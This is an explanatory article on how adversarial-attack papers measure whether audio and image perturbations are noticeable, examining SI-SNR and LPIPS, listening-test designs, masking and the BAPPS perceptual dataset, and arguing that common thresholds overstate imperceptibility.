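# LPIPS and SI-SNR as measures of how noticeable adversarial audio and image changes are

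## Hidden perturbations and how to test whether people notice them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, sound or other input that is meant to make a machine-learning model fail. The clean input is the input before that change. Attack researchers usually also want people not to notice the change. They tend to support claims that people won't notice it with a distortion score, which a program computes from the clean and changed files without any human viewers or listeners.

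In the best-known image example, from 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues slightly changed the pixel values of photographs that a leading classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier then gave them different labels. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) remark in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that such a photograph typically looks the same to a person as it did before. An attacker who can inspect the model calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's error, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error, and repeats the process.

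A cap keeps the result close to the original. This cap is the perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change that the attacker permits at any one pixel or, in audio, at any one sample. If x is the clean input and δ the perturbation, the model receives

x′ = x + δ, where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel or sample i.

A budget of 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255 allows a pixel at 120 to change to any value from 112 to 128. A digital recording is also a list of numbers, called samples, often 16,000 for each second of speech, which software commonly scales to between −1 and 1. *GhostPrefix* (2026), an attack on speech recognisers, uses a budget of 0.02 on that scale, so each sample can change by up to a fiftieth of the maximum amplitude.

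Some programs remove background noise from speech in video calls. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) computed noise that, when mixed into a voice recording, makes such a program output gibberish. Instead of using a single ε, they allowed more noise at the times and frequencies where the voice is loud enough to make it inaudible (an effect called masking) and less everywhere else.

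The attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that the perturbation makes wrong. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly on clean inputs and the perturbation makes 450 of those answers wrong, the rate is 50%. The 100 questions that the model got wrong on clean inputs do not count.

This rate means little by itself, because anyone can make a classifier stop answering "cat" by swapping the cat photograph for one of a dog. Gilmer and colleagues therefore want the attacker to face meaningful restrictions. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) add a practical reason: if ordinary people can tell a perturbed recording from its clean version, somebody will probably discard it before it reaches the system. They list several ways to measure imperceptibility, including the size of the perturbation, its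 energy relative to the clean sound, and user studies, and they call human perception the most direct. It is also the slowest and most expensive, which partly explains why researchers so often use a computed score instead. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on models that process audio, video and text together. They wrote that attacks can succeed at low perceptual distortion, by which they meant an LPIPS (a distance between two images, computed from a neural network's features) of at most 0.08 and an SI-SNR (an energy ratio between two waveforms) above 0 dB.

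### Full-reference metrics, decibels and pictures of sound

Both scores are full-reference metrics, meaning a program computes them by comparing the perturbed input with its clean original. Speech engineers also call such metrics intrusive, and they call metrics that grade a recording without the original non-intrusive. A full-reference comparison can detect differences far too small for anyone to hear, and it can also report large differences that hardly matter to a listener. Schwarzer and colleagues give the example of a recording that starts a few milliseconds late. The average squared difference between the two waveforms can be very large because peaks line up with troughs, but the speech stays almost exactly as intelligible as before.

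Audio scores are usually in decibels, which express a ratio on a logarithmic scale. For two energies, the formula is 10 × log₁₀(E₁/E₂). Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the equivalent formula for two amplitudes is 20 × log₁₀(A₁/A₂).

| Decibels | Energy ratio | Amplitude ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | about 4 | about 2 |
| 20 | 100 | 10 |

A negative decibel value means the second sound has more energy than the first. At −6 dB, it has about four times as much. Adding decibels multiplies the energy ratios, so 26 dB, which is 20 dB plus 6 dB, means a ratio of about 100 times 4, or 400.

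In an attack's signal-to-noise ratio, the clean sound is the signal and the perturbation is the noise, so a higher ratio means a relatively weaker perturbation. The ratio depends on the level of the clean sound as well as the perturbation budget. If a voice has an average amplitude of 0.1 and the budget limits the perturbation to 0.02, the perturbation has at most a fifth of the voice's amplitude, and the ratio is at least 14 dB. In a quiet passage where the voice falls to 0.02, the same budget allows a perturbation as strong as the voice, which gives a ratio of 0 dB. The ratio also does not measure loudness in the room. Turning up the volume raises the voice and the perturbation together, so the ratio stays the same even though a faint hiss may become audible.

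LPIPS needs images, so applying it to audio means making a picture of the sound first. The usual picture is the log-mel spectrogram. A program cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, for instance 25 milliseconds long with a new one every 10 milliseconds, and computes how much energy each slice holds at each frequency. It then pools the frequencies into bands, often 80 of them, spaced on the mel scale, which roughly follows the way people judge pitch. A common formula is

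m = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700), with f in hertz.

The step from 100 to 200 Hz covers about 133 mels and the step from 5,000 to 5,100 Hz only about 20, so the bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Finally, the program takes the logarithm of the energy in each band. Ten seconds of sound become a grid of about 1,000 columns (time) by 80 rows (pitch), with brightness showing loudness. The grid leaves out some information, including the exact timing of the waves within a slice and any detail finer than a band.

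### What "imperceptible" can mean

Attack papers use the word "imperceptible" to mean at least three different things: that a person comparing the original and perturbed versions cannot tell them apart, that a person who has only the perturbed version notices nothing odd, or that a person still understands the content. Gilmer and colleagues make much the same distinctions in their list of constraints on an attacker, which includes indistinguishable perturbations, non-suspicious inputs and content-preserving perturbations.

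Their examples show how much these constraints can differ. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match wants to evade software that detects copyrighted video. The viewers are on the streamer's side and will tolerate an odd crop or a thick border as long as they can follow the fight, so the alteration can be obvious if it preserves the content. A television advertisement that hides a command for a voice assistant must not make people in the living room suspicious, but they have no clean copy to compare it with.

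If people cannot tell the two versions apart even side by side, the altered one probably won't seem suspicious on its own or change what they understand. The reverse does not hold, because a faint hiss may be obvious in direct comparison but pass for a poor microphone when heard alone. Loud static arouses suspicion at once but can leave every word clear. A skilful edit that replaces one word with another may sound natural while changing what the speaker said.

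A full-reference metric resembles the side-by-side comparison because both use the original. An unsuspecting listener instead judges a recording against expectations of how it should sound, so using the metric to predict whether that listener would notice something requires a further inference.

### The tests, and what guessing scores in each

| Test | Task | Bears on | Result if the person perceives nothing |
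|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | Say whether two items are identical | Telling apart | 50% correct, if half the pairs are identical |
| Two-alternative forced choice | Say which of two items is closer to a reference | Telling apart, or ranking two changes | 50% |
| ABX | Hear A, B and X; say whether X is A or B | Telling apart | 50% |
| MUSHRA | Rate several versions from 0 to 100 against a known reference | Size of the impairment | Clean and perturbed versions get the same ratings on average |
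| Single clip without the original | Describe or judge the clip | Suspicion | The rate at which people find fault with clean clips |
| Transcription | Write down the words | Understanding | Close to 0% of words correct |

Same/different tests are simple to run, but their results are easy to misread. A cautious participant who always answers "same" gets every identical pair right and every changed pair wrong. Researchers who report only the changed pairs could mistake this caution for a failure to notice the changes. The informative measure is how much more often people answer "different" for changed pairs than for identical ones.

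When one of the two items in a two-alternative forced choice test is an untouched copy of the reference, there is a right answer, and a score of 50% means people did no better than guessing. Many studies use the test differently. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025), listeners heard a music clip and two perturbed versions of it, and chose the version that sounded more like the clip. These choices rank the perturbations by how close they sound to the original, but an even split might mean that neither change was audible or that both were equally obvious.

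ABX removes this ambiguity, since X is one of the other two, and the listener doesn't have to describe the difference. It is a demanding test of an attack because the listener knows there may be a difference and can compare the sounds directly. Schwarzer and colleagues used ABX to test the sound that goes into the noise remover, and transcription to test the speech that comes out.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) defines MUSHRA in *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015). Listeners rate several versions of each item, including an unlabelled copy of the reference and at least two "anchors", which are copies without the higher frequencies (one keeps only those below 3.5 kHz, the other those below 7 kHz). These copies serve as a check on the listener, and the analysis excludes anyone who rates the unlabelled reference below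 90 on more than 15% of the items. But the method is meant for medium and large impairments, and ITU warns that results may be invalid when most test conditions score between 80 and 100. A MUSHRA score of 92 for a perturbed clip is therefore weak evidence that the perturbation is inaudible.

ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015) is a separate standard for very small impairments. The listener hears a known reference and two unlabelled versions, one of them clean, and grades the unlabelled versions from 5 ("imperceptible") through 4 ("perceptible, but not annoying") to 1 ("very annoying"). The standard calls for expert listeners, who train on the defects beforehand. They can switch between versions almost instantly, because memory for fine detail in sound fades fast.

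To test whether people find a sample suspicious, experimenters have to withhold the original and preferably the purpose of the test. *GhostPrefix* played 20 participants adversarial clips interspersed with clips of traffic noise, alarms and door knocks, told them that all the clips were ordinary recordings of everyday sounds, and did not mention attacks. The harmless clips provide a baseline, since people sometimes find an ordinary door knock strange.

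Other designs have different chance levels. *GhostWord* (2026) hides a trigger inside a single spoken word. Listeners chose which of three candidate words was corrupted or answered "None". Every clip contained a corrupted word, so "None" was always wrong. Guessing at random among the four answers is therefore right 25% of the time, or 33% if the listener never chooses "None".

Transcription yields a word error rate, which is the number of wrongly inserted, dropped or replaced words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the speaker says "turn off the kitchen light" and the listener writes "turn on the kitchen light please", one replacement and one insertion, divided by five words, give a rate of 40%. This rate should be compared with the rate for the clean recording, because people mishear clean speech too. The test should also specify whose words it covers, because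 an attacker who hides a spoken command would like the original soundtrack to stay clear and the added voice to be unintelligible. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026), 16 participants reported separately whether they noticed a voice laid over a video and whether they understood what it said.

### When a test finds nothing

In an ABX test of 20 trials, a person who guesses throughout gets 15 or more right about 2% of the time and 14 or more about 6% of the time. By common convention, a score counts as evidence that the person heard a difference only if guessing would produce a score that high less than 5% of the time, so the person needs at least 15 correct answers.

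Suppose a listener hears the perturbation in four trials out of ten and guesses in the rest. This listener will be right 70% of the time in the long run, but will get at least 15 of 20 trials right in only about 42% of tests. In the other 58% or so, the experimenter would record "no significant difference" for a perturbation the listener regularly hears.

Pooling several people's answers can hide the few who notice the change. Suppose ten listeners do 20 trials each, and one hears the change every time while the other nine guess. Their expected total is 110 correct out of 200, or 55%, and guessing alone would produce a total at least that high about 9% of the time. Scoring each listener separately can instead make a lucky guesser look like someone who hears the change. If 20 people all guess, the probability that at least one gets 15 or more of 20 trials right is about a third, so anyone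 who scores well should be tested again.

The ITU accepts a null result only after the experimenters have shown that the test was sensitive enough to find a difference. They can show this by including anchors, which are defects that expert listeners are known to detect. If the panel misses the anchors, the experimenters must run the test again. *Hearing's Blind Spots* (2026), a paper on speech synthesis, uses such anchors in a pilot where the author was the only listener and did six ABX trials per condition. The author calls the pilot too small to establish that any of the changes are inaudible. Guessing gives at least five correct answers out of six about 11% of the time, so only a perfect score would count as evidence that the listener heard a difference.

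## What the scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio measures and what 0 dB means

Turning down the volume of a recording worsens its ordinary signal-to-noise ratio, because nearly every sample then differs from the clean version. The scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio (SI-SNR) avoids this by first scaling the clean recording to match the perturbed one as closely as possible, then counting only the remaining difference as noise. Many papers call the same quantity the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio (SI-SDR).

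### The calculation

Let x be the clean signal and x′ the perturbed one, each a list of samples. The inner product ⟨x′, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching samples, and the energy ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared samples of x.

1. Subtract from each signal its own average, so that both vary around zero.
2. Compute α = ⟨x′, x⟩ / ‖x‖². The scaled copy αx is the projection of x′ onto x. Of all louder and quieter copies of the clean signal, it is the closest to the perturbed one.
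3. Subtract that copy from the perturbed signal to get the remainder, e = x′ − αx.
4. Compare the two energies: SI-SNR = 10 × log₁₀(‖αx‖² / ‖e‖²).

*Voice Signal Processing for Machine Learning. The Case of Speaker Isolation* (Ganchev, 2024) derives α from the condition that the remainder, αx − x′, contains none of the clean signal x, or ⟨αx, αx − x′⟩ = 0. If the remainder contained any of it, a slightly louder or quieter copy of the clean signal would fit x′ better.

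Suppose a clean signal has four samples, x = (1, −1, 1, −1), and the added noise is (1, 1, −1, −1). Both already average zero. The perturbed signal is x′ = (2, 0, 0, −2), so ⟨x′, x⟩ = 2 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 4. The energy of x is also 4, so α = 1. The remainder is therefore exactly the added noise, whose energy is also 4, and the score is 10 × log₁₀(4/4) = 0 dB. With half as much noise, (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), the remainder's energy is 1 and the score is about 6 dB. With a tenth of the original noise, the remainder's energy is 0.04, a hundredth of the signal's, and the score is 20 dB.

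Some papers skip the first step, subtracting the averages. Hussain and colleagues include it, as does *Time-domain speaker extraction network* (2020), which describes a program that picks one person's voice out of a mixture. Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues argued in *SDR* (2018) for using the score as a standard measure, but the formula they give omits this step. The choice matters if faulty equipment adds the same constant to every sample. If the clean signal has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1 and the constant is also 0.1, the formula without the first step gives 0 dB, even though a steady constant makes no sound. The full procedure removes the constant and leaves no remainder, so the score is infinite.

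### Why speech researchers wanted it

Le Roux and colleagues wanted a fair way to compare programs for source separation, which split a mixed recording into its individual voices or instruments. Researchers who make their own mixtures have the original voices, so they can check a program's output against them. Hundreds of papers did this with a toolkit called BSS_eval. Before making the comparison, its most widely used function passed the original voice through a filter with 512 coefficients, chosen to match the output as closely as possible. One possible justification was that the room changes a voice on its way to the microphone, and a program should not be penalized for that. However, such a flexible filter can also remove whole frequency ranges from the original until it resembles a badly damaged output.

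To show the problem, Le Roux and colleagues took one recorded sentence and trained a filter to make its SI-SNR as low as possible. The filter kept only a couple of narrow bands of the spectrum. SI-SNR fell to −4.7 dB, but the toolkit's ratio was still 11.6 dB. They also added white noise (equally strong at all frequencies) to the same sentence at 15 dB and deleted more and more frequencies. SI-SNR fell steadily, but the toolkit's ratio stayed between 10 and 15 dB until almost nothing remained, and even rose when 40% of the frequencies were gone.

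A program can raise the plain signal-to-noise ratio by turning its output down. In the example above, halving the perturbed signal gives (1, 0, 0, −1). The difference from x is now (0, −1, 1, 0), with an energy of 2, so the plain ratio rises from 0 to 3 dB although only the volume has changed. SI-SNR stays at 0 dB because α is now 0.5, and the scaled copy and the remainder each have an energy of 1.

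These are good reasons to prefer SI-SNR for ranking separation programs, but they have little to do with whether anybody hears a difference. Le Roux and colleagues report no listening test and propose no value above which a change becomes inaudible.

Hussain and colleagues adopted SI-SNR for attacks because it reflects the shape of the waveform and not its overall amplitude. This is useful because their software divides each perturbed recording by its highest peak before computing the model's input, and an ordinary signal-to-noise ratio computed after that step would count the change in volume as noise.

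### The score as a correlation

SI-SNR contains no more information than the correlation between the two signals. Once both average zero, their correlation is

ρ = ⟨x′, x⟩ / (‖x′‖ × ‖x‖),

which is 1 if the waveforms have the same shape and 0 if they are unrelated. The energy of the projection is ‖αx‖² = ⟨x′, x⟩² / ‖x‖², and by the definition of ρ this equals ρ²‖x′‖². The projection and the remainder are at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem their energies add up to ‖x′‖². The remainder therefore has the energy (1 − ρ²)‖x′‖². Dividing one by the other gives

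SI-SNR = 10 × log₁₀(ρ² / (1 − ρ²)).

A score of 0 dB requires ρ² = 1/2, or a correlation of about 0.71. Scheibler (2021), in *SDR — Medium Rare with Fast Computations*, proves a general version of this formula, with the squared cosine of an angle in place of ρ². This is the angle between the two signals when each is treated as a vector with one coordinate per sample, and at 0 dB it is 45 degrees. *On Loss Functions for Supervised Monaural Time-Domain Speech Enhancement* (2019) also notes that training a program to maximise SI-SNR is equivalent to maximising the correlation between its output and the clean speech.

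The last two columns of this table assume that the added sound is unrelated to the clean one.

| SI-SNR | Correlation | Angle | Energy of the added sound, relative to the clean sound | Rise in total level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 dB | 0.45 | 63° | about 4 times | 7 dB |
| 0 dB | 0.71 | 45° | equal | 3 dB |
| 6 dB | 0.89 | 27° | a quarter | 1 dB |
| 10 dB | 0.95 | 18° | a tenth | 0.4 dB |
| 20 dB | 0.995 | 6° | a hundredth | 0.04 dB |

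The scale has no upper or lower limit, and nothing special happens to the waveform at 0 dB. The position of the zero depends on how the formula ignores volume. The usual formula compares the perturbed signal with the rescaled copy of the clean signal that lies closest to it. *Two-stage model and optimal SI-SNR for monaural multi-speaker speech separation* (Ma, Li and Jia, 2020) describes an alternative that uses the copy giving the highest ratio, which works out to 10 × log₁₀(1/sin²θ), where θ is the angle between the signals. Two signals 45 degrees apart score 3 dB on this version, and no pair can score below 0 dB, so requiring a score above 0 dB would exclude almost nothing. For unprocessed mixtures of two voices and background noise, Ma and colleagues found an average of −5.7 dB with the usual formula and 1.8 dB with the alternative.

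### What 0 dB sounds like

Suppose the perturbation is unrelated to the clean sound, as hiss is to speech. Then α is close to 1 and the remainder is nearly the whole perturbation. At 0 dB, as Hussain and colleagues note, the added sound has as much energy as the original, so the total energy doubles and the level rises by 10 × log₁₀(2), or about 3 dB.

Listeners can detect smaller changes in level than that. In experiments where a steady sound becomes slightly stronger, the just noticeable difference is typically around 1 dB at a comfortable volume, and closer to 0.5 dB for broadband noise. An unrelated sound raises the level by 1 dB when it has about 26% of the original's energy, which is an SI-SNR of about 6 dB. A 0.5 dB rise requires about 12%, or an SI-SNR of 9 dB. An attentive listener with both versions of a steady sound should therefore be able to tell them apart at 0 dB by total level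 alone.

The level of speech varies by much more than 3 dB within a sentence, so someone who hears only the perturbed version would hardly notice that it is 3 dB too loud. An experimenter can also remove this cue by matching the volume of the two versions. The added sound would still be present, and a listener can usually recognise it by its character, such as a hiss behind a voice, whatever the total level.

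In a speech-in-noise hearing test, the tester plays short sentences in steady noise and adjusts the noise level until the listener repeats half of them correctly. People with normal hearing typically reach this point with the noise several decibels stronger than the voice, at a negative SI-SNR. At 0 dB they can usually follow nearly all of a simple sentence, but they hear the noise plainly. A score of 0 dB is therefore consistent with a weaker meaning of "imperceptible", that a person still understands the content, but it does not support the claim that a person cannot tell the original and altered audio apart.

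Two people talking at once, equally loudly, are another example of a score of about 0 dB, if one voice is the clean signal and the other is the perturbation. *LibriMix* (Cosentino, Pariente and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of such mixtures, made from audiobook recordings to train and test separation programs. Before any processing, the mixtures of two voices without background noise had an average SI-SNR of 0.0 dB. Mixtures of three voices averaged between −3.4 and −3.7 dB, because the other two voices together then count as the perturbation.

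For people who work on separation, 0 dB thus means a mixture that has not yet been separated. Conv-TasNet, a neural network that separates voices, improved the two-voice mixtures by 14.7 to 16 dB. Le Roux and colleagues list an improvement of 14.6 dB for the same network on wsj0-2mix, an older collection in which one voice is up to 5 dB stronger than the other. Cosentino and colleagues describe the voices that such programs separate on wsj0-2mix as almost indistinguishable from the originals. This is their impression, not a test result, but if they are right, nearly clean speech is about 15 dB above the value that the attack study called low distortion.

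### Low scores for changes that nobody hears

A low score doesn't prove that a change is audible, because SI-SNR, like the average squared difference, can change sharply with a small delay. Delaying a steady 1,000 Hz tone, sampled 16,000 times a second, by two samples (0.125 milliseconds) shifts it by an eighth of a cycle, or 45 degrees. The correlation between the original and the delayed tone is then cos 45° ≈ 0.71, which gives an SI-SNR of 0 dB. With a delay of four samples, the correlation is zero and the score falls to minus infinity. All three versions sound the same to a person who hears them one after the other.

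A digital attack that only adds noise to a file does not shift the recording in time, so a shift can't explain a score of 0 dB for such an attack. Shifts matter when an attacker plays the perturbed sound through a loudspeaker and records it again, because the path through the air delays the sound and adds echoes. The delay and echoes can lower the score a great deal even without a perturbation.

Very low frequencies can have a similar effect. A rumble at 10 Hz with as much energy as the speech gives 0 dB, but most loudspeakers barely reproduce it and people barely hear it. Subtracting the average doesn't remove the rumble, because it swings above and below zero.

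The clean input may also contain noise of its own, which the calculation treats as part of the signal to preserve. *A Study of the Scale Invariant Signal to Distortion Ratio* (2025) shows that when researchers test a separation program against a noisy recording, and the noise is unrelated to the voice, even perfect recovery of the voice scores no higher than the recording's own signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose a clip for an attack experiment was filmed on a street and the voice is 10 dB stronger than the traffic. Removing the traffic completely would give an SI-SNR of 10 dB. So would adding unrelated noise with a tenth of the clip's total energy, although a listener would notice that the first change makes the recording cleaner and the second makes it noisier.

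Ganchev's examples are changes that have little effect on how well people understand speech. Telephone systems often add faint static and cut off frequencies outside 300 to 3,400 Hz. SI-SNR falls in both cases because only a constant change in volume leaves it unchanged.

### High scores for changes that people hear

Because SI-SNR ignores overall volume, it can miss changes that a listener would notice. If a perturbation halves every sample, the level drops by 6 dB, which is easy to hear when comparing the two versions, but the score is infinite because a scaled copy of the clean signal counts as a perfect match. *AudioScopeV2* (2022) describes how this affected the evaluation of programs that isolate the sounds of objects visible in a video. The evaluation also measured how well the programs suppressed sounds from outside the picture, so a program could improve that result by turning everything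 down, without any loss in SI-SNR. The paper therefore also reports the plain signal-to-noise ratio and warns that SI-SNR alone can lead to false conclusions.

SI-SNR makes larger errors because it ignores timing, adding up energy over the whole recording. Suppose a 10-second clip of speech contains a 10-millisecond click with ten times the speech's average power. The click lasts a thousandth as long as the clip, so it has a hundredth of the speech's energy. If its waveform is unrelated to the speech, the SI-SNR is 20 dB. A faint, even hiss with a hundredth of the speech's power would also score 20 dB. But if the click falls in a pause between two words, no speech masks it and a listener will hear it.

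Making the clip longer improves the score without making the click any quieter. In a 100-second recording with the same average power, the same click gives 30 dB. Conversely, Ganchev warns that a very short distortion can lower the score for a whole recording. A 10-millisecond click with 1,000 times the average power brings the 10-second clip to 0 dB, although 99.9% of the clip is untouched.

Silence in the clean recording can distort the comparison in the same way. Suppose one person speaks for one second of a 10-second clip and another speaks throughout. If both voices have the same total energy, the first must have ten times the power of the second while speaking, a difference of 10 dB. Cosentino and colleagues note that one voice can be almost inaudible in such mixtures at a nominal 0 dB. In their own mixtures, they set each voice's level using a standard measure of perceived loudness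 that silences do not affect. The resulting signal-to-noise ratios still varied around 0 dB, with a standard deviation of 4.1 dB.

Scoring each short piece of a recording separately shows where the changes are, but the average of those scores can differ considerably from the score for the whole recording. *Music Demixing Challenge 2021* (Mitsufuji, Fabbro and colleagues, 2021) compared several such measures on the output of a music-separation program. Across four groups of instruments, the plain signal-to-noise ratio for whole songs had an average correlation of 0.89 with the SI-SNR for whole songs, but only 0.50 with the mean SI-SNR of one-second pieces. A paper that reports a single number should therefore state the length of the clips and how it averaged the scores.

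### Masking, and why the same energy can be loud or hidden

The inner ear separates sound by frequency along a membrane. Each place on the membrane responds most strongly to one frequency but also responds to neighbouring ones. A strong sound therefore moves a whole stretch of the membrane, and it can mask a weak sound at a nearby frequency, which adds too little to that motion for the listener to detect it. Masking is strongest within a range called a critical band, which is roughly 150 Hz wide around 1,000 Hz and several hundred hertz wide around 4,000 Hz. Outside the band, a sound masks higher frequencies more effectively than lower ones.

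Masking also extends in time. After a loud sound stops, a faint one can remain inaudible for about a tenth of a second. A loud sound can even hide a faint one that comes a few milliseconds before it. The same click may therefore go unheard just after a stressed vowel but stand out in a long pause.

How well one sound hides another depends on whether it is a tone or noise, as well as on its strength. Designers of audio compression commonly assume that noise can hide a tone in the same band if the tone is about 5 dB weaker. For a tone to hide noise, the noise must usually be more than 20 dB weaker. At a ratio of 10 dB, a whistle might be inaudible under a waterfall, while hiss added to a flute note would be easy to hear.

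Noise shaping uses these effects. A program estimates how strong an added sound can be in each frequency band at each moment before people hear it, then distributes the noise to stay below that limit. Compressed music formats such as MP3 put their rounding errors where the music masks them. Schwarzer and colleagues shaped their adversarial noise on the same principle.

Two noises with the same SI-SNR can differ greatly in how audible they are, depending on how their energy is distributed across frequency and time. Suppose a voice recording covers frequencies up to 8,000 Hz and has 99.9% of its energy below 4,000 Hz. White noise with one hundredth of the voice's energy gives an SI-SNR of 20 dB. Half of the noise energy, equal to 0.5% of the voice's energy, lies above 4,000 Hz, where the voice has only 0.1% of its energy. The noise there is five times as strong as the voice, or 7 dB stronger,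 and a listener is likely to hear a hiss. If the noise has the same total energy but follows the voice in every band from moment to moment, the SI-SNR is still 20 dB. The noise is then 20 dB weaker than the voice everywhere and fades out in the pauses, which makes it much harder to hear.

Shaping has limits, however. A recording can be divided into small patches, each covering one critical band for a short moment. If an unrelated added sound is weaker than the clean sound in every patch, its total energy is also smaller, so the SI-SNR is above 0 dB. At 0 dB, the added sound must therefore be at least as strong as the clean sound in at least one patch, and it raises the level there by 3 dB or more.

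By the designers' figures, even a good masker can only hide sounds at least about 5 dB weaker than itself, so a perturbation that stays hidden in every patch must be at least about 5 dB weaker than the clean sound in total. Its SI-SNR will then be about 5 dB or higher, and above 20 dB if the clean sound consists mostly of pure tones. This rule of thumb applies to perturbations that are unrelated to the clean sound, at audible frequencies and ordinary volumes, so it doesn't cover the delayed tone or the 10 Hz rumble. Under this rule, ordinary added noise at 0 dB is likely to be audible, however it is shaped, to someone who can compare the result with the original.

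## What LPIPS measures in images and in pictures of sound

SI-SNR compares two waveforms sample by sample, and the simplest image metrics compare two pictures pixel by pixel. These comparisons often don't match human judgments of similarity. For instance, blurring a photograph changes most pixels only slightly, so the average squared difference stays small, but a viewer notices the lost detail at once. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which compares how a neural network responds to the two images.

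### The calculation

LPIPS uses AlexNet, VGG or SqueezeNet, a network that other researchers had already trained to name the objects in about 1.3 million photographs. Each layer slides a set of small filters across the picture and records how strongly each filter responds at every position. These responses are called features. Filters in the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and those in later layers respond to textures and parts of objects.

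1. Pass both images through the same network and record the features at several layers (five for AlexNet and VGG).
2. At each position, treat the features as a list of numbers, one per filter, and divide the list by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares).
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each difference by that filter's weight, square the results and add them up.
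4. Average over all positions in the layer.
5. Add up the averages for all the layers.

As a formula,

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (yₗₚ − y′ₗₚ)‖²,

where l runs over the layers, p over the Nₗ positions in a layer, y and y′ are the normalised features of the two images, wₗ holds the weights, and ⊙ means multiplying item by item. Identical images score 0, and larger values mean less similar images.

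A simple example uses a network with one layer and two filters, both with a weight of 1. The clean image gives the features (3, 4) at every position and the perturbed image gives (4, 3). LPIPS divides each vector by its length, 5, to get (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The differences are −0.2 and 0.2, their squares are 0.04 each, and the sum is 0.08. Every position gives the same result, so LPIPS is 0.08. The attack study called this value low distortion, but the example can't show whether the change is visible, because these features could come from either an obvious change or an imperceptible one.

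Normalising the features removes their overall strength. If the perturbed image gave (6, 8) instead, every filter would respond twice as strongly but LPIPS would be 0. With all weights at 1, the score depends only on the angle between the two lists, which is about 16 degrees in the example. SI-SNR also depends on an angle, but it uses one for the whole recording, whereas LPIPS uses one for every position in every layer. Hussain and colleagues' formula for their audio version leaves out the normalisation. As printed, it would give 1² + 1² = 2 for the same example. Their program may well have normalised the features anyway, since the standard software does.

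The weights are the "learned" part of LPIPS. In the standard version, Zhang and colleagues kept the network fixed and fitted only these weights, 1,152 for AlexNet and 1,472 for VGG, to people's judgments. They did not allow negative weights, because a bigger difference in some feature should never make two images count as closer. About half of the AlexNet weights ended up at exactly zero. In the first layer, whose filters work closest to the pixels, 79.7% were zero, so most of those filters have no effect on the score. In the last layer, only 27.7% were zero.

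### The judgments behind the weights

Zhang and colleagues collected the judgments in a dataset called BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity), which consists of 64 by 64 pixel patches cut from photographs. They chose small patches partly so that people would compare fine detail rather than the subject of the picture.

They distorted the patches with 20 ordinary image operations, such as noise, blur, colour shifts, warping and JPEG compression, and with 308 sequences of two operations. They also trained 96 neural networks whose output had flaws typical of such networks. A further test set contained the output of real programs that sharpen small images, remove blur from video, create in-between video frames or colour black-and-white pictures.

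In the main test, a two-alternative forced choice, people saw an original patch and two altered versions and chose the one closer to the original, taking about three seconds per choice. They worked online on their own screens, so nobody controlled the brightness or the viewing distance. To check their attention, the experimenters included pairs with an obvious answer, and about 90% of the participants got at least 14 of 15 right.

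| Part of BAPPS | Question | Examples | Judgments per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, distorted patches | Which is closer? | 151,400 | 2 |
| Test set, distorted patches | Which is closer? | 9,400 | 5 |
| Test set, output of real programs | Which is closer? | 26,900 | 5 |
| Separate same/different test | Are these the same? | 9,600 | 3 |

In the forced-choice test, a metric's choice is the version with the smaller distance. Its score is the share of people who made the same choice, so if four of five people chose the left patch, a metric thatFavors it scores 80%. Random guessing scores 50% on average. The human score is the rate at which one person would agree with another, which for a four-to-one split is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%.

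| Method | Distorted patches | Output of real programs | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 82.6% | 69.5% | 73.9% |
| LPIPS with SqueezeNet | 79.8% | 65.1% | 70.0% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78.7% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 79.4% | 64.1% | 69.2% |
| AlexNet features, equal weights | 76.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| Untrained network, random filters | 70.6% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| SSIM (local brightness, contrast and structure) | 69.7% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
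| Squared pixel difference | 68.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |

The results for real programs are the fairer comparison, because the weights were fitted to the same kinds of distortion that appear in the first column. On the real programs, LPIPS with AlexNet closes a little more than half of the gap between squared pixel differences and humans. Nearly all of that gain comes from AlexNet's features, since fitting the weights raises the score only from 65.0% to 65.3%.

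Part of LPIPS's advantage also depends on the kinds of distortion in BAPPS. Zhang and colleagues tested the AlexNet features on TID2013, an older collection of 3,000 distorted images, and found that they did about as well as FSIMc, an older metric that compares edges and other local details. But on the ordinary distortions in BAPPS, FSIMc scored 61.4% and the equally weighted AlexNet features scored 70.6%. The researchers think this is probably because BAPPS includes shifts and warps, which the older metrics handle badly. LPIPS may have less of an advantage on attacks that only add noise, since they don't shift or warp the image.

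### The same/different test and the correlation of 0.928

People choosing the closer of two patches may use different criteria, such as colour or sharpness. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which each question had a right answer. Participants saw an original patch for one second, a quarter-second blank gap, and then another patch for one second, and said whether the two patches were the same. Each person judged 160 pairs with a distortion and 40 check pairs, of which 32 were identical and eight had heavy noise.

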